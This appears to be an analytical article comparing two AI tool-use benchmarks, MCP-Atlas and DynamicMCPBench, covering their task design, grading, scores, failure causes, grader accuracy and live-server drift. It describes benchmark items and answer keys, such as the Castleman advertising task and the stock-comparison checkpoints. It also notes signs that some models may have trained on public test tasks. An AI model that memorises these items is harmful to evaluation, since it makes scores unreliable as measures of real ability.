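*MCP-Atlas* uses 220 live tools on 36 servers, including GitHub, Notion, Slack and Google Maps, but mostly avoids tasks whose answers change over time. Experts wrote its 1,000 tasks, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each, and were told to choose information that would stay valid throughout the evaluation.

For each task, the model can use 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average. About four are necessary, and the rest are plausible distractors. The requests never name a tool, and 98.6 percent of them require tools from at least two servers.

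In one public task, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about advertising controls. The user also wants the date and locality of whichever of their advertising campaigns had the highest engagement rate, among those that started between 2015 and 2023. Three of the twelve available tools are enough: one for searching research papers and two for searching Notion, which holds the campaign data. The distractors include tools for searching Slack and looking up internet domain names.

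The user expects one winning campaign, but three are tied. The answer key has five claims, and a model judge scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The table shows likely grades for two imperfect answers.

| Claim | Answer that gives only one of the tied campaigns | Answer that omits the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's author, year and title | 1 | 1 |
| The abstract | 1 | 0 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15 percent | 0 | 1 |
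| Their three start dates | 0.5 | 1 |
| Their three localities | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 (fail) | 0.8 (pass) |

An answer passes if its average score is at least 0.75. All claims have equal weight, so an answer can miss any one of five and still pass. The answer without the abstract therefore passes, although the abstract was the first thing the user asked for.

The judge receives the final answer and one claim at a time, but not the tool calls. A model can therefore reach the facts by any route. However, a lucky guess also earns full credit, and sending an unwanted Slack message along the way doesn't lower the score.

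*MCP-Atlas* handles changing data partly by asking about stable facts. In the Castleman task, for example, the published abstract stays the same and the campaigns began years ago. The judge can accept values within 5 percent for numbers that may shift a little. The evaluation software keeps each server program at a fixed version, restarts it between tasks, and allows retries after errors. It can't control the services that those programs contact, so the paper calls its results a snapshot from May 2026 and warns that some tasks may become impossible or trivial. The team plans to publish new scores when it detects such changes. Because the benchmark favors stable answers, it has few questions about today's news or prices, even though current information is one of the main reasons to give a model live tools.

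### Scores and failures on MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* tested 20 models and graded every answer with three judges. The table shows a selection, with a stricter pass mark of 0.90 in the last column.

| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini judge, pass mark 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 82.2% | 79.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 74.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 76.4% | 61.8% |
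| GLM-5.1 (open model) | 75.6% | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.7% | 57.7% | 36.4% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 43.6% | 31.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 38.7% | 27.1% |

The choice of judge changes a model's score by 2 to 5 points, enough to reorder the top models. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second with the Gemini judge and fifth with the Claude judge, so there is no sign that the Claude judge favoured a model from its own family. The pass mark has a larger effect. Muse Spark's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from 7 points to 15 under the stricter mark, because more of the GPT-5.5 answers that pass the looser mark are incomplete.

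In April 2026, Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, changed the judge, added retries, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It rescored every model, so earlier scores are not comparable with later ones. By June the top score was 83.6 percent.

AI companies also run the test with their own software. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* lists 83.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google and 83.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. It also lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.8, 82.2 percent in Anthropic's test and about 77.8 percent in one by Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. The choice of software can therefore change a score by more than the gaps between the leading models. These scores are from mid-2026, and the strongest models at the end of the year have probably exceeded them. There may be little room left for improvement, since errors in the claims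 could keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.

Half of the tasks are public, along with their answers, and the other half are private. The team divided them at random, but 19 of the 20 models did better on the public half. OpenAI's models scored an average of 8.4 points higher on it and Anthropic's scored 4.8 points higher, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower. An easier public half should have helped all models about equally, so some models may have seen the public tasks in training. The paper rightly doesn't conclude this, because it has only a few models from each company.

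The paper's most quoted result is its breakdown of why models fail. A language model compared the trajectory of each failed answer with a reference solution and chose the main cause from a list of eleven. Of about 6,900 failures, 36.7 percent were tool-call errors, such as wrong arguments or the wrong tool. The other 63.3 percent were what the paper calls cognitive failures, such as misunderstanding the request or combining correct results wrongly.

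That split depends heavily on how the paper classifies stopping too early, the most common cause at 18.7 percent. The paper counts it as cognitive, but a model that stops early has often failed to make a call that the task needed. Counting it as a tool-use failure would raise the tool-related share to 55.4 percent. The data better support the narrower conclusion that models seldom fail because they write a bad call. Wrong arguments were the main cause of only 6.9 percent of failures, and the wrong tool of 9.0 percent. These figures are approximate, because the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with the diagnoses.

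Models also fail in different ways. In 40 percent of o3 Pro's failures, the main problem was that it called no tool when it needed one. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely stopped early, but combining results wrongly caused 25 and 20 percent of their failures, respectively. Strong models' errors are therefore often in the final answer, and checking only the tool calls would miss them.

### DynamicMCPBench: from a live run to a recorded test

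Expert-written tasks cost a lot and gradually go out of date. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, automated the process so that other teams can generate new tasks on their own servers. The system, from July 2026, creates and runs a task like this:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of a server's tools and writes a goal that a user might have.
2. An agent pursues the goal with the live tools, and software records each call and response. Servers that can change data run in a sandbox.
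3. If the agent succeeds, another model turns the recording into a task. It writes a request that names no tools and a list of effect checkpoints, which are calls or results that every correct solution should include. It can also require a certain order or add minefields, as in ToolSandbox.
4. Software checks the recording against the new checkpoints and discards the task if any of them fail.
5. Tested models attempt the task with the recorded responses instead of the live tools. This is called replay.

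In the paper's example, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request lists current stock information, the latest quarterly earnings and a year of prices. The first agent made 11 calls, which became these checkpoints:

| What the model must obtain or write | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|
| Current stock information | `get_tickers_info` for all three companies |
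| Earnings | `get_earnings` with quarterly figures |
| Prices | `download` or `get_price_history` for one year |
| Balance sheets | `get_financials` with yearly figures |
| Income statements | `get_financials` with yearly figures |
| A final message | A message with the companies' names and the terms "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

This list is stricter than the request in some ways and more lenient in others. It requires balance sheets, which are relevant to financial health but which the user didn't list, so a model that fetched only the three listed items would fail. The earnings checkpoint doesn't name a company, so a model could pass it with Apple's earnings alone. Kamiński and colleagues write that they never grade the final answer, but the last checkpoint searches it for particular words, without checking whether the comparison is correct.

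The grader also usually checks less than the word "effect" suggests. Booking a flight has the effect of creating a booking, but 88 percent of the tasks only read data. For those, the main "effect" is a successful call to an accepted tool with suitable arguments. The method is therefore closer to flexible call matching than to a final-state check for most tasks.

Replay serves stored responses, as ComplexFuncBench does, and returns an error for any call that isn't similar enough to a recorded one. For example, the price checkpoint accepts `get_price_history`, but the first agent used `download`, so the recording has no response for `get_price_history` and a model that called it would get an error. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limitation because live testing would make a model's score depend on the date.

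### Long tasks and low scores

The team tested 24 models on 750 tasks across 121 servers. For each task, a model had the necessary tools plus eight distractors and had to succeed in all three attempts (pass^3). Scores ranged from 7.2 percent for the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 to 51.2 percent for Qwen3.7-Max. Of the tasks, 31 percent were solved by none of the models and 2 percent by all of them.

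The test didn't include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 51 percent was not the best possible result in mid-2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.1 percent and GPT-5.4 mini 25.7. GLM-5.1 came second with 50.3, but some of the tasks came from its own model family, and it did much better on those. Without them it scored 46.4 and fell to third.

The average score fell as tasks required longer chains of tools, from 39 percent for one or two tools to 23 percent for three or four and 13 percent for five or more. This decline probably exaggerates how much worse models are at long tasks, because longer tasks give the grader, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct steps, independently of one another, it would fail 5 percent of perfect one-step solutions and 40 percent of perfect ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

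The main test leaves out the difficulty of finding the tools. For 150 of the tasks, the team had a search program choose eight tools from all 1,168, and the scores of four models fell by 16 to 23 points. The program found all the necessary tools for only 48 percent of those tasks. Dangerous actions were much less of a problem, as models triggered a minefield in only 75 of the 8,496 runs where they could have.

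### How often the grader is right

People reviewed all 750 results of Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model the team ran on its own hardware. Some results had more than one reviewer, which brought the total to 975 verdicts.

| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed it | 488 | 26 | 514 |
| Grader failed it | 230 | 231 | 461 |
| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

People agreed with the grader in 74 percent of cases. They confirmed 95 percent of its passes but only half of its failures. They also judged the model successful in 74 percent of cases, while the grader judged it successful in 53 percent. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model did what the task required, but a failure is weak evidence that it did not.

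The paper's abstract calls the scoring reliable and cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76. That number measures how often the reviewers agreed with one another about whether the grader was right. For agreement between people and the grader, the table gives an expected chance agreement of about 51 percent, and Cohen's kappa is then:

κ = (0.737 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.46

This is only moderate agreement. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, but a strict grader can also change the ranking. If one model tends to choose the same tools as the agents that made the recordings, and another finds equally good alternatives, the grader will penalize only the second. The review covered a single model, so this possibility remains open.

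At least 104 of the 750 tasks are also faulty, because their checkpoints are not satisfied by their own recordings. The team found these when it checked every task, having started such checks only after creating some of them. According to the paper, the faulty tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to be left unsolved by every model. They would therefore make up about 40 percent of the unsolved tasks, so the 31 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many tasks are beyond these models. Among the sound tasks, it would be about 21 percent.

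Kamiński and colleagues report that leaving out the faulty tasks raises every model's score by about six points and doesn't change the ranking. The increase can't be that large for the weaker models. SmolLM3 solved 54 of the 750 tasks, so its score on the remaining 646 could be at most 8.4 percent, a gain of 1.2 points. The team still should have left the faulty tasks out of the main results, since it knew which ones they were.

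### How much the live servers changed

*DynamicMCPBench* also includes one of the few direct measurements of drift on MCP servers. The team repeated the calls from 246 recordings on the live servers, leaving out servers that can change data. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33 percent returned the same result as before and 67 percent a different one. Only 0.4 percent had clearly broken because the tool's interface had changed or its data had disappeared.

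| Type of server | Completed calls | Same result as before |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance | 74 | 58% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% |
| Law | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

Law servers account for 46 percent of the calls and lower the average somewhat. Without them, about 39 percent of the results stayed the same.

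The team couldn't identify why another 320 calls failed. If all of them were permanent faults, 26 percent of calls would have broken, not far below the 30 percent of APIs that failed in the 2024 audit of ToolBench. The team retried failed calls only once, so it can't separate permanent faults from brief outages. The true share of calls with permanent faults is between 0.4 and 26 percent, too wide a range to show whether MCP servers are more dependable than RapidAPI's services were.

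The evidence that responses change is much stronger, but it doesn't show how quickly they change, because the paper doesn't report how much time passed between the recordings and the repeated calls. A response can also change without affecting the correct answer. For example, a search tool might return the same papers in a new order, or a weather tool might add a new timestamp. Repeating each call after a minute would have shown how much of the 67 percent was this kind of noise.

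Even with these limits, the measurement shows that a server can respond to every call and still make a stored answer wrong, which a check for dead servers would miss.

### Should a benchmark grade answers or effects?

*MCP-Atlas* grades what the model tells the user, while *DynamicMCPBench* mainly grades the actions it took. Three models appear in both benchmarks, and two of them rank in the opposite order from one benchmark to the other. The table shows single-attempt results for both.

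| Model | *MCP-Atlas* | *DynamicMCPBench* |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.5% |

The grading method may not be the reason, because the tasks also differ and *MCP-Atlas* ran GPT-5.4 mini at a very high reasoning setting but Claude Haiku 4.5 at its default. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would have to grade the same trajectories both ways.

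The case for grading answers is that the answer is what the user receives. A model could fetch all the right financial data, pass every checkpoint in the example, and still report Microsoft's earnings as Apple's. The diagnoses in *MCP-Atlas* suggest that strong models often make this kind of mistake. Grading answers also lets a model use any tools, including ones the task's author never considered.

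Grading effects is better for tasks that change something, since an answer can report a change that was never made. It also doesn't require a reference answer, which may be out of date or wrong. Human reviewers found only 79 percent of the reference answers in *DynamicMCPBench* fully correct, so grading against them would have failed many good solutions.

Outdated answers are a serious problem when grading answers on live servers, but much less of one under replay, because the recorded responses never change and so neither do the correct answers. Experts could write claims from each recording, and those claims would stay valid for as long as the recording was used. At the 4.6 hours per task that *MCP-Atlas* needed, 750 tasks would take about 3,450 hours, though starting from a finished recording should be faster.

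That work would be worthwhile for the 88 percent of tasks that only read data, because claims test whether the user got correct information, which the current checkpoints mostly don't do. The other 12 percent need a check of the data itself, and also a check of the answer when the user expects a report.
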